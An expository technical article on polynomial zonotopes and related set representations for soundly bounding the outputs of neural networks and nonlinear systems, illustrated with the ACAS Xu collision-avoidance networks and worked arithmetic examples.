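# Polynomial zonotopes for propagating uncertainty through nonlinear models, and the cost of higher-order terms

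## Bounding a model's output when its input is uncertain

A polynomial zonotope compactly describes a set of points as all the values a polynomial can take when each of its few variables ranges from −1 to 1. Engineers use polynomial zonotopes to work out what a neural network, or a physical system that changes over time, can do when its input is uncertain. They start with the set of all inputs that might occur, carry the whole set through the calculation, and end with a set that contains every possible output. The technique belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system meets a requirement rather than only testing it on examples.

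### An aircraft, an image and an unsafe output

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which the intruder lies, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the advisory with the lowest score is the one to follow.

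Suppose the instruments place an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, on an almost opposite heading, with both aircraft flying faster than 960 feet per second. "Clear of conflict" would be a dangerous output here. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties to check on the prototype networks, and one is that no combination of values within those margins produces this output.

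For an image classifier, the margin is a small number δ by which each pixel's value may rise or fall, and the bad outcome is a change of label. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if it assigns the same label to every input whose coordinates all lie within δ of the original. Whether a network is robust at an input can depend on a small difference in δ. At one test point of an aircraft network, they found inputs within 0.05 that change the advisory and proved that none exist within 0.025.

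Both questions belong to open-loop verification, which checks a single run of the network against a requirement for every input in a given set. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that an open-loop proof does not show that two aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn command. In closed-loop verification, the network controls a system, and each output changes the state that becomes the next input. The requirement then applies to the whole sequence of states, for example that the system reaches a goal region without entering an unsafe one.

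### Why samples cannot prove safety

Testing a model on many inputs can miss errors, because the inputs vary continuously and any finite sample leaves gaps. Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judge this insufficient for the networks, which could still give a wrong advisory for an untested input.

Bak and Tran measured how easily random simulation can miss failures. They simulated the prototype networks together with the aircraft they steer in batches of 1.5 million random encounters, under ideal conditions (perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight). In 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude, they found an average of 17.07 near-collisions per batch. In another 100 batches, where the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07. That is about seven near-collisions in 150 million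 runs, so at least 93 of those batches contained none. In the random near-collisions with a closing gap, the aircraft steered by the networks never flew faster than 343 feet per second. By working backwards from collision states, using sets of states instead of single points, Bak and Tran found a near-collision at 964.1 feet per second, so failures occur over a much wider range of conditions than the random simulations showed.

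A single bad sample does prove danger. To prove safety one has to account for all inputs at once.

### What a sound enclosure proves

Let X be the set of allowed inputs, Y* the set of outputs that the network produces from X, and S the set of unsafe outputs. Ideally, one would compute Y* and check whether it intersects S. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Their exact solver took 28,156 seconds in total to prove the head-on property for 42 of the aircraft networks, and it timed out on a property that covered almost the full operating range of one network.

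The practical alternative is to compute a larger set Y that is easier to describe. Y is a sound enclosure if it certainly contains every value the model can produce for the given inputs; it may also contain values the model never produces. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) gives the inference in one line:

Y ∩ S = ∅ implies Y* ∩ S = ∅

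If the enclosure misses the unsafe set, so do the true outputs, but an enclosure that overlaps the unsafe set doesn't show that any true output is unsafe. For example, if the true outputs fill the range from 1 to 3 and everything above 4 is unsafe, an enclosure from 0.5 to 3.8 proves safety. An enclosure from 0 to 5 proves nothing, because it overlaps the unsafe range, even though no true output lies in the overlap. Verifiers for large networks usually work this way, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes as sound but incomplete. When the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, proving safety requires either a tighter enclosure or splitting X into pieces and bounding each one separately, while proving danger requires an actual input that produces an unsafe output.

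The guarantee must also cover the computer's rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and state that they therefore could not guarantee soundness. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) present DeepZ, a zonotope-based robustness certifier that does include rounding errors in its bounds.

### The network as a chain of layers

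A feed-forward network alternates two kinds of operation. In the notation of Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, the input is y₀ = x, and layer i computes

yᵢ = μ(Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ a vector of constants. Multiplying by the one and adding the other is the affine part of the layer. The activation function μ then acts on each coordinate separately. Three choices are common:

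- ReLU: μ(x) = max(0, x)
- sigmoid: μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)
- hyperbolic tangent (tanh): μ(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

The last layer often has no activation function. Each aircraft network has six hidden layers with 50 ReLU neurons apiece.

A verifier encloses the output of the first layer, uses that enclosure as the input set for the second layer, and repeats this for each remaining layer. Each enclosure contains the true output set of its layer, so the last one contains every possible output of the model. Any excess from an early layer is passed on to all the later ones, which is why the type of set matters so much.

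### Intervals and the loss of dependence

The enclosure that takes the least computation gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, take x in [2, 4] and y in [−3, 2], so the sum lies in [−1, 6] and the product in [−12, 8]. These bounds are as tight as possible if the two quantities are unrelated.

Interval arithmetic can give too wide a range when both quantities depend on the same input. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the interval rule for subtraction returns [−2, 2]. Its lower bound is the smallest first value minus the largest second value, −1 − 1 = −2, and its upper bound is the largest first value minus the smallest second value, 1 − (−1) = 2. An interval records only its two endpoints, not where the uncertainty came from, so the rule has to allow for x being −1 in one place and 1 in the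 other. This problem arises at every layer of a neural network, because the neurons in a layer share their inputs and the next layer adds and subtracts their outputs.

For x(10 − x) with x in [3, 5], interval arithmetic gives [15, 35], five times as wide as the true range [21, 25]. Narrowing the input to [3.9, 4.1] still gives a result five times as wide as the true range. Over a chain of steps, these ratios tend to multiply. Stolfi and de Figueiredo show a function whose iterates quickly converge to about 0.559, while the interval bounds on them diverge.

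### Zonotopes keep the shared source

A zonotope repairs this by giving each source of uncertainty a name. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators. Each generator has its own factor αᵢ, an unknown number between −1 and 1 that stands for one source of uncertainty:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₚgₚ : every αᵢ in [−1, 1] }

Any box of inputs can be written in this form. The distance to the intruder, which ranges from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, becomes 1650 + 150α₁. The intruder's direction becomes 0.06α₂, and each of the other three inputs gets its own factor.

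In the earlier subtraction example, x lies in [−1, 1], so we can write x = α₁. Then x − x = α₁ − α₁ = 0, because both occurrences of x have the same factor and cancel.

Shared factors help short of full cancellation as well. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give an example with two quantities, in which

x = 20 − 4α₁ + 2α₃ + 3α₄
y = 10 − 2α₁ + α₂ − α₄

Taken separately, x ranges over [11, 29] and y over [6, 14]. But x reaches 29 only if α₁ = −1 and α₃ = α₄ = 1, and then y = 11 + α₂, which lies between 10 and 12. The two intervals alone would allow any y from 6 to 14. The points (x, y) that can occur form an eight-sided polygon inside the rectangle [11, 29] × [6, 14]. The polygon is convex and symmetric about its centre, as is every zonotope, in any number of dimensions.

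Affine layers cause no loss at all. Multiplying by W and adding b gives

W(c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ) + b = (Wc + b) + α₁(Wg₁) + … + αₚ(Wgₚ)

which is again a zonotope, with the same factors and the same number of generators, and which contains the true outputs of the affine part and nothing else. Suppose two neurons compute u = 1 + 2x and v = x − 1 from x = α₁, and the next layer needs u − 2v. The factor drops out and leaves exactly 3. Intervals would give [−1, 7].

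The smallest value of a linear function wᵀz + b over a zonotope also has an exact formula, wᵀc + b − (|wᵀg₁| + … + |wᵀgₚ|), which *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses for safety checks. In the aircraft case, the function can be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for, say, "strong left". If the minimum is positive, "strong left" always scores lower, so "clear of conflict" can never be the advisory.

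Activation functions are the part of the model whose output a zonotope cannot represent exactly. The usual remedy is to approximate the curve with a straight line and add a new factor to cover the error.

Plain zonotopes are still used because they are fast to compute with. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, used them to bound how far the outputs of an ACAS Xu network move when its numbers are rounded to a few bits. Over 150 experiments, the calculation took 0.002 seconds on average, nearly 300 times faster than an established method that tracks linear relations between neurons. The zonotope bounds were tighter than that method's at the smallest input margin, with an average width of 2.3 against 8.5, but looser at the largest, with 1,108.4 against 435.0.

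The excess builds up with wide input sets and long chains. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which each time step's output zonotope became the next step's input set.

With three-layer networks, every enclosure stayed finite. With eight layers, the same paper reports a median enclosure size above one million after eleven steps, and the calculation failed in 26 of 60 runs. The experiment also reduced the number of generators after every step, which itself makes the enclosures somewhat larger.

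### Squares, products and curved sets

A zonotope's formula is linear in its factors, so it cannot include terms such as α₁² or α₁α₂, which nonlinear models often produce.

De Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002), in *Affine Arithmetic*, work through (10 + x)(10 − x) for x in [−2, 2]. The true range is [96, 100], but interval arithmetic gives [64, 144]. Substituting x = 2α₁, with α₁ in [−1, 1], cancels the first-degree terms and leaves 100 − 4α₁². Storing this as a zonotope requires replacing α₁² with a new factor, which gives [96, 104]. This is much narrower than the interval result but still twice as wide as the true range. A more careful rule that accounts for squares never being negative recovers [96, 100].

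Even the careful rule loses the link between x² and x. For x² + x with x = α₁ in [−1, 1], the square lies between 0 and 1, so the zonotope stores it as 0.5 + 0.5α₂, where α₂ is new and unrelated to α₁. Adding x gives a range of [−1, 2], the same as interval arithmetic. The sum never reaches −1, because x² is close to 1 when x is close to −1, and its true minimum is −0.25.

The same loss occurs when different factors are multiplied. Stolfi and de Figueiredo multiply 30 − 4α₁ + 2α₂ by 20 + 3α₁ + α₃. The constant and first-degree terms come to 600 + 10α₁ + 40α₂ + 30α₃, which a zonotope can hold. The remainder, (−4α₁ + 2α₂)(3α₁ + α₃), never exceeds 24 in size, so they replace it with 24α₄. The resulting range is 1.42 times as wide as the true one, compared with 3.26 times for intervals. That width is tolerable after one multiplication, but every later step treats α₄ as independent even though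 it is a function of the other three factors, so later terms in those factors cannot cancel against it.

Zonotopes are also convex, which limits how tightly they can enclose a non-convex set. As α₁ runs from −1 to 1, the point (α₁, α₁²) traces an arc of a parabola. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a zonotope that contains the arc must also contain the region between the arc and the line joining its ends. If an unsafe output lies in that region, no zonotope around the whole arc can prove safety, however many generators it has. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the output sets of neural networks usually have complicated shapes, so convex enclosures are often too loose for verification. Polynomial zonotopes can represent curved, non-convex sets because they keep terms such as α₁² and α₁α₂ in the formula, with generators of their own.

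## How polynomial zonotopes represent products of uncertain quantities

A polynomial zonotope records terms such as α₁² and α₁α₂ in an exponent matrix, a table of whole numbers that specifies which product of factors multiplies each generator. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) introduced this form in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, and Kochdumper and colleagues later applied it to neural networks.

### The definition, column by column

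A polynomial zonotope consists of a centre c, dependent generators g₁, g₂, …, an exponent matrix E and independent generators d₁, d₂, …. The centre and the generators are vectors. E has one row for each of the factors α₁, …, αₚ and one column for each dependent generator. Together they describe the set

PZ = { c + Σᵢ α₁^E(1,i) · … · αₚ^E(p,i) · gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼdⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ in [−1, 1] }

The entry E(k,i) is the power of αₖ in the monomial that multiplies gᵢ, and it is zero if αₖ is absent from that monomial. The same αₖ can occur in many monomials, so changing its value can change several terms at once, whereas each βⱼ multiplies only one generator.

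Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the definition with a two-dimensional set. Its centre is (4, 4), it has one independent generator, (1, 0), and its dependent generators are these:

| Column of E | Power of α₁ | Power of α₂ | Monomial | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | α₁ | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | α₂ | (1, 2) |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | α₁³α₂ | (2, 2) |

Written out, a point of the set is

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0)

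The centre and the first two columns alone would give a parallelogram. The third column shifts each point by up to (2, 2) in either direction. The values of α₁ and α₂ already determine this shift through the product α₁³α₂, which bends the shape. The independent generator then spreads every point by one unit to the left and right. With four generators in two dimensions, the set has order 2.

The set is not convex. Setting α₁ = −1, α₂ = 1, β₁ = −1 gives the point (0, 4), and setting α₁ = 1, α₂ = −1, β₁ = −1 gives (2, 0). Their midpoint is (1, 2). The second coordinate equals 2 only if α₂ = −1/(1 + α₁³), which requires α₁ ≥ 0, and the first coordinate is then at least 2. The set therefore does not contain the midpoint, but any zonotope enclosing the set must, because zonotopes are convex.

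The same set can also be written as a pair of polynomials, one for each coordinate: 4 + 2α₁ + α₂ + 2α₁³α₂ + β₁ and 4 + 2α₂ + 2α₁³α₂. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) defines polynomial zonotopes this way, as vectors of polynomials. The polynomials are easier for a person to read, while the matrices suit a computer, which can apply one operation to a whole matrix.

An ordinary zonotope is the special case in which every monomial is a single factor, so each column of E has one 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any box of inputs is a zonotope, so it also has this form.

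Any polynomial zonotope can be written with dependent generators alone. In the example, renaming β₁ as α₃ makes (1, 0) a dependent generator and adds a row and a column to E, but the set stays the same. Separating the two types of generator saves computation, as Kochdumper (2022) explains in *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Calculations with dependent generators are exact but slow, while those with independent generators are fast but often enlarge the set. The usual compromise is to make large generators dependent and small ones independent.

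### Identifiers and two kinds of addition

Suppose two polynomial zonotopes each contain a factor labelled α₁. The label could refer to the same unknown in both, such as the distance to the intruder, or to two unrelated unknowns. To distinguish these cases, Kochdumper and Althoff give every dependent factor an integer identifier and store the identifiers next to the exponent matrix. Factors with equal identifiers represent the same unknown, and each new source of uncertainty gets an unused identifier.

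Before two sets can share a calculation, their exponent matrices need the same rows. Kochdumper gives an example with

P₁ = (1, 4) + α₁(1, 1) + α₁³(2, 0)
P₂ = (2, 2) + α₁(1, 0) + α₁²α₂(1, 3)

P₁ has no row for α₂. The merging step adds one, filled with zeros, and this leaves P₁ unchanged as a set.

There are now two ways to add P₁ and P₂. Minkowski addition forms every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other, as if the two had nothing to do with each other. In practice this means giving all factors new identifiers, so that P₂ becomes (2, 2) + α₃(1, 0) + α₃²α₄(1, 3) before the addition. Exact addition keeps the identifiers, and terms with the same monomial combine:

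(3, 6) + α₁(2, 1) + α₁³(2, 0) + α₁²α₂(1, 3)

The Minkowski sum always contains the exact sum, because setting α₃ = α₁ and α₄ = α₂ gives the exact sum. It is therefore sound even when the two sets share factors, but it may be too large.

How much Minkowski addition overestimates the range depends on which terms would have cancelled. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, consider a system whose state x follows the rule "new x = −x + u", where a controller holds the input u constant for two steps. Both x and u can start anywhere in [−1, 1]. With x = α₁ and u = α₂, the state after one step is −α₁ + α₂. After two steps it is α₁ − α₂ + α₂ = α₁, its starting value, which lies in [−1, 1]. Minkowski addition gives [−2, 2] after the first step and [−3, 3] after the second, which is three times the true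 width.

The factors in that example occur only to the first power, so an ordinary zonotope with identifiers would work equally well. In a polynomial zonotope, higher monomials can also cancel, as when 2α₁³α₂ in one set cancels −2α₁³α₂ in another. A clean-up step called compact does this by finding identical columns in E and adding their generators. It also adds the generator of any all-zero column to the centre, since a monomial whose exponents are all zero equals 1.

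Exact addition helps only with dependent factors, because it concatenates the two sets' lists of independent generators. For x = α₁ + 0.1β₁, exact addition of x and −x cancels α₁ but leaves 0.1β₁ − 0.1β₂, so the result is [−0.2, 0.2] instead of 0. Exact addition is also sound only if equal identifiers stand for the same unknown. If two unrelated measurements shared an identifier by mistake, their uncertainty could cancel in the computation while remaining in the real system.

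Keeping the identifiers throughout a calculation also makes the final enclosure more useful. In *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019) apply this to reachable sets, which contain all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. If α₁ still represents a starting value in the final formula, restricting α₁ to part of its range gives an enclosure of the states reachable from that part alone. This takes almost no time, whereas earlier methods had to recompute the reachable set from the beginning. They use it, among other things, to search for starting states from which a system violates its requirement.

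### A product worked by hand

Take x = 2 + α₁ and y = 2 − α₁ + 0.5α₂. Both depend on α₁, and in opposite directions: y tends to be small when x is large. Multiplying out gives

xy = 4 − 2α₁ + α₂ + 2α₁ − α₁² + 0.5α₁α₂
 = 4 + α₂ − α₁² + 0.5α₁α₂

The two first-degree terms in α₁ cancel, leaving a one-dimensional polynomial zonotope with centre 4, generators 1, −1 and 0.5, and an exponent matrix with columns (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). This is exactly the set of true products.

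For x in [1, 3] and y in [0.5, 3.5], interval arithmetic bounds the product xy by [0.5, 10.5]. The upper bound can't be reached because it requires x = 3 and y = 3.5 together, but x = 3 means α₁ = 1, and then y is at most 1.5.

A simple way to bound the polynomial is to bound each term separately. The term α₂ lies in [−1, 1], −α₁² in [−1, 0] and 0.5α₁α₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], so xy lies in [1.5, 5.5]. The exact range is a little smaller. Since α₂ appears only in α₂(1 + 0.5α₁), and the bracket is always positive, the product is largest when α₂ = 1 and smallest when α₂ = −1. With α₂ = 1, it equals 5 + 0.5α₁ − α₁², which peaks at 5.0625 when α₁ = 0.25. With α₂ = −1, its minimum is 1.5, at α₁ = 1. Bounding term by term overestimates the maximum by 0.4375 because it combines −α₁² = 0 with α₁α₂ = 1, which cannot both hold.

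An ordinary zonotope can match the term-by-term bounds. Trapiello and colleagues enclose the product of two zonotopes by replacing all the second-degree terms with one new factor. In this example, their rule gives 3.5 + α₂ + α₃, which also has the range [1.5, 5.5], so the extra monomials would provide no benefit if the calculation ended with the product.

The difference appears when the calculation continues. Suppose the next step adds x² to the product. In the polynomial form,

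x² = 4 + 4α₁ + α₁²
xy + x² = 8 + 4α₁ + α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂

and the two squares cancel. Bounding term by term now gives [2.5, 13.5], against an exact range of [3.5, 13.5]. The zonotope has already turned −α₁² into part of α₃, and it needs another new factor for the square in x², so it arrives at 8 + 4α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + 0.5α₄, with the range [1.5, 14.5]. That is 30 per cent wider than the true range, while the polynomial result is 10 per cent wider. The polynomial zonotope can still use the relation between the two squares because it never gave the first one a new name.

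### Quadratic maps: exponents add, coefficients multiply

The product xy is a quadratic map. Such a map takes a vector s and returns a vector whose i-th coordinate is sᵀQᵢs, where Qᵢ is a constant matrix. Any weighted sum of squares and pairwise products of the coordinates of s has this form. For xy, s is (x, y) and the matrix has a 1 in its first row and second column and zeros elsewhere.

To apply the map to a polynomial zonotope, it helps to treat the centre as one more generator, with a column of zeros in E. (Kochdumper and Althoff stored it this way in 2019.) If there are no independent generators, every point is a sum of terms mⱼgⱼ, where mⱼ is the monomial for column j. Inserting this sum on both sides of Qᵢ gives

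sᵀQᵢs = Σⱼ Σₗ (mⱼmₗ) · (gⱼᵀQᵢgₗ)

Each pair of old terms j and l produces one new term, with monomial mⱼmₗ. Multiplying powers of the same factor adds their exponents, so the new term's exponent column is the sum of columns j and l. Its coefficient is the number gⱼᵀQᵢgₗ.

In the worked example, α₁ from x and 0.5α₂ from y have exponent columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the two terms adds the columns to give (1, 1) and multiplies the coefficients to give 0.5, so the product is 0.5α₁α₂. Multiplying 2 from x by −α₁ from y gives −2α₁, and multiplying α₁ from x by 2 from y gives 2α₁. Both products have the exponent column (1, 0) and their coefficients sum to zero, so the compact step cancels them.

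The matrices Qᵢ affect only the coefficients, so all outputs of the map share one exponent matrix, and its new columns need to be calculated only once. For cubic and higher maps, the same procedure multiplies the result by the original set again.

The new set is exactly the image of the old one. A polynomial zonotope without independent generators therefore stays a polynomial zonotope under any polynomial map, just as a zonotope stays a zonotope under an affine map. However, multiplication produces a term for every pair of terms, so the number of terms is squared before any of them merge.

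### Products that involve independent generators

Products that involve an independent factor are harder to represent, because a product such as α₁β₁ ties β₁ to another factor. If β₁ then occurs in several monomials, it no longer fits the definition of an independent factor. Keeping all these products would mean making β₁ a dependent factor and storing a term for every pair it appears in.

Kochdumper and Althoff avoid this by enclosing the products. Their procedure temporarily renames every β as an additional α and forms all the pairs as above. Terms that contain only the original dependent factors stay as they are. In each term that contains a former β, a new independent factor replaces the monomial. If all the powers in the monomial are even, its value lies between 0 and 1, so 0.5 + 0.5β replaces it instead of β, which ranges over [−1, 1].

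Take s = α₁ + 0.1β₁ and square it:

s² = α₁² + 0.2α₁β₁ + 0.01β₁²

The first term stays, the second becomes 0.2β₂, and the third becomes 0.005 + 0.005β₃. The result, 0.005 + α₁² + 0.2β₂ + 0.005β₃, has the range [−0.2, 1.21]. The true range is [0, 1.21], so the upper bound is exact, but the lower bound allows negative values that a square cannot take.

With the sizes reversed, s = 0.1α₁ + β₁, the same procedure also returns [−0.2, 1.21]. But only 0.01α₁² keeps its link to the input. The large term β₁² becomes 0.5 + 0.5β₃, which no later step can relate to s. Large generators should therefore be dependent, because the procedure drops the links of independent generators at the first multiplication, and losing a small generator's link matters less.

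Trapiello and colleagues do not make this distinction. Their polynotopes use the same kind of exponent matrix but give every factor an identifier, including the factors that represent approximation errors. Products of an input factor and an error factor can therefore remain in the formula as ordinary monomials. This preserves more of the relations between terms, but only a separate reduction step limits the number of terms.

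### One time step of a nonlinear system

Kochdumper and Althoff show the gain from keeping a square on the differential equation

dx/dt = −x + x²

with a starting value anywhere in [−1, 1], so that x(0) = α₁, and a time step of length 1. Their method, which goes back to Althoff (2013), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets*, separates the linear part of the equation from the rest. The equation dx/dt = −x has a known solution, in which the starting value shrinks to e⁻¹, or 0.368, of its size after one unit of time. The method treats the square as an input that keeps its initial value x(0)² throughout the step. A constant input v adds (1 − e⁻¹)v, or 0.632v, to the state. The two contributions are therefore

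0.368α₁ and 0.632α₁²

An ordinary zonotope has to replace α₁² with 0.5 + 0.5α₂, as in the earlier example of x² + x. The sum of the two contributions is then 0.368α₁ + 0.316 + 0.316α₂, which has the range [−0.368, 1]. A polynomial zonotope stores α₁² itself, and exact addition keeps its link to the linear term. The sum is then 0.368α₁ + 0.632α₁², which has its minimum near α₁ = −0.29 and the range [−0.054, 1]. The ordinary zonotope's range is about 30 per cent wider, and a similar excess arises at every further step.

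Neither interval is yet a sound enclosure of the state at time 1. The exact solution starting at −1 reaches about −0.225, which is below −0.054. Holding the square fixed pushes the state too far up, because the square starts at 1 and shrinks as x approaches zero. The full method corrects for this by using Minkowski addition to add a set that covers the change during the step. The zonotope version also needs this correction, even though its interval already happens to contain −0.225.

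A step of length 1 keeps the numbers simple but makes the correction large. Althoff argues that the correction becomes small for the short steps that such calculations normally use, and his test on a two-variable oscillator used steps of 0.005. With short steps, the linear term and the square account for most of the set, and the accuracy depends mainly on how well the representation preserves the dependence between them.

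### From a full list of monomials to a sparse one

Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013 to represent the non-convex sets that a quadratic approximation of a nonlinear system produces from convex ones. Earlier methods replaced the system with a linear one in each time step. When the approximation error became too large, they had to split the set and follow the pieces separately, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A quadratic approximation is more accurate, but enclosing its non-convex result in a convex set would have lost the extra accuracy.

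His definition already had dependent and independent factors, and he proved that the quadratic map of any zonotope is exactly a polynomial zonotope. Instead of using an exponent matrix, the definition fixed a maximum degree in advance and reserved a generator for every monomial up to that degree, in a set order. For two factors and degree 2, the monomials are α₁, α₂, α₁², α₂² and α₁α₂. A generator's position identifies its monomial, so exact addition only has to add the generators in matching positions.

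A fixed sequence reserves space for monomials that a particular set doesn't need. Kochdumper gives the extreme case of α₁ + … + α₁₉ + α₂₀¹⁰, which has 20 terms but requires 30,045,015 generators in the full list. A fixed sequence also can't represent terms above its maximum degree. Squaring α₁², for example, gives α₁⁴, which a list of degree 2 can't hold. To square a polynomial zonotope, Althoff therefore enclosed it in a zonotope and squared the zonotope instead. This kept the result within degree 2 but lost the relations that the original second-degree terms carried.

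Adjé, Garoche and Werey (2014) arrived at a similar representation in *Quadratic Zonotopes* through work on static analysis, which derives guarantees about a computer program from its code. They started from affine arithmetic, which Comba and Stolfi had proposed in the early 1990s and applied mathematicians later extended to products of two factors. Adjé and colleagues applied this extension to several program variables at once. For each variable, their form stores a constant, the first-degree terms and a matrix of coefficients for the products αᵢαⱼ.

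Multiplying two such forms produces third- and fourth-degree terms, which go into three additional error terms with ranges [−1, 1], [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. The one-sided ranges help with a term such as α₁⁴, which is never negative and so needs to widen the set only upwards. The bounds also include rounding errors.

The sparse form of 2019 removed the limit on the degree. Because the exponent matrix lists only the monomials that occur, a term such as α₁³α₂ takes one column whatever its degree, and squaring a set no longer requires enclosing it first. Storing the exponents takes some extra memory and finding equal columns takes some extra time, but the calculation still requires less computation overall. For a quadratic map with as many outputs as inputs, and sets whose order stays bounded, Kochdumper's comparison implies that the work grows as n⁴ in the dimension n, compared with n⁵ for Althoff's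 degree-2 form.

### Taylor models and polytopes

Taylor models are an older representation that also uses polynomials. A Taylor model is a polynomial in variables that range over a box, plus an interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's approximation error. Researchers use Taylor models for the same tasks as polynomial zonotopes, including bounding functions and computing reachable sets.

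Any Taylor model converts to a polynomial zonotope. The conversion rescales every variable to a factor between −1 and 1, expands the polynomial and turns the remainder into independent generators. For example, take the polynomial x² for x in [1, 3] with the remainder [−0.1, 0.3]. Substituting x = 2 + α₁ gives 4 + 4α₁ + α₁², and the remainder is 0.1 + 0.2β₁. The polynomial zonotope is

4.1 + 4α₁ + α₁² + 0.2β₁

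Kochdumper shows that the conversion also works in the other direction, so Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can represent the same sets. Althoff had observed this in 2013 for Taylor models whose inputs form a box. The two are organised differently, however. A Taylor model's remainder is always a box, with one interval for each coordinate, whereas a polynomial zonotope's independent generators can point in any direction. Althoff adds that keeping dependent and independent factors separate makes it easier to enclose the set in a zonotope or to reduce the number of its generators.

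Polytopes are the other family that polynomial zonotopes include. A bounded polytope is the smallest convex set that contains a given list of corner points, such as a triangle or a cube. Most polytopes are not zonotopes. A triangle, for instance, isn't one because it isn't symmetric about a centre. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes*, prove that every bounded polytope can be written as a polynomial zonotope using only the exponents 0 and 1.

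Their proof builds the polytope from its corners. A single corner is a polynomial zonotope with a centre and no generators. The smallest convex set containing two convex sets consists of all points

0.5(1 + λ)s₁ + 0.5(1 − λ)s₂

with s₁ from one set, s₂ from the other and λ in [−1, 1]. Since λ has the same range as a factor, it can simply become a new one. Multiplying it by the terms of s₁ and s₂ produces products of factors, which a polynomial zonotope can hold.

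For a triangle with corners (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the base is the segment α₁(2, 0). Joining it to the top corner with a new factor α₂ gives

0.5(1 + α₂) · α₁(2, 0) + 0.5(1 − α₂) · (0, 2) = (0, 1) + α₁(1, 0) + α₂(0, −1) + α₁α₂(1, 0)

When α₂ = 1, the formula gives the whole base of the triangle, and when α₂ = −1, the terms in α₁ cancel and only the top corner remains. The product α₁α₂ narrows the triangle towards the top, and without it the formula would describe a rectangle.

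However, exponents of 0 and 1 don't guarantee that the set is a polytope. Kochdumper and Althoff give an example that is a polytope, with the terms α₁(1.5, −0.5), α₂(−0.5, −2) and α₁α₂(−0.5, 0.5). Swapping the generators of α₁ and α₁α₂ gives a set that is not a polytope, even though the centre and the three vectors are the same.

The same paper remarks that Taylor models cannot represent arbitrary polytopes, which conflicts with the equivalence Kochdumper later set out. The triangle above is a pair of polynomials over a box of two variables, so it is a Taylor model with zero remainder, and other polytopes can be constructed the same way. The remark could hold only if a Taylor model were not allowed additional variables such as α₂.

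Building convex sets from smaller ones is straightforward, but intersecting sets is harder because the intersection of two polynomial zonotopes need not be a polynomial zonotope. An extension called constrained polynomial zonotopes makes intersections possible by adding equations that the factors must satisfy.

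## Passing an uncertain set through a nonlinear layer

A polynomial zonotope without independent generators passes through affine and polynomial maps exactly, but ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are not polynomials. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore replace each neuron's activation function with a polynomial that approximates it over the inputs the neuron can receive. They evaluate this polynomial on the set and enlarge the result to cover the approximation error.

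### The steps for one layer

Suppose a polynomial zonotope already encloses the outputs of the previous layer. For each neuron, the algorithm then does the following:

1. Multiply the set by the neuron's row of weights and add its constant. This gives a one-dimensional polynomial zonotope for the neuron's input x.
2. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u for x.
3. Choose a polynomial g that approximates the activation function μ on [l, u]. Kochdumper and colleagues use quadratics, g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃.
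4. Evaluate g on the one-dimensional set.
5. Find two numbers, d₁ and d₂, such that μ(x) − g(x) lies between them for every x in [l, u].
6. Add the interval [d₁, d₂] to the result, as the constant (d₁ + d₂)/2 plus a new independent factor multiplied by (d₂ − d₁)/2.

The one-dimensional results become the coordinates of a new polynomial zonotope, which encloses the layer's output. All its coordinates use the same factors and exponent matrix, so the set still records how the neurons' outputs depend on each other. The algorithm then moves on to the next layer.

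Any input the network can receive gives the neuron a value x in [l, u]. The set from step 4 contains g(x), and the interval from step 6 covers the difference between g(x) and μ(x), so the final set contains the true output and the result is sound. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this argument depends only on the polynomial's error bound. A badly chosen polynomial makes the enclosure loose but still sound.

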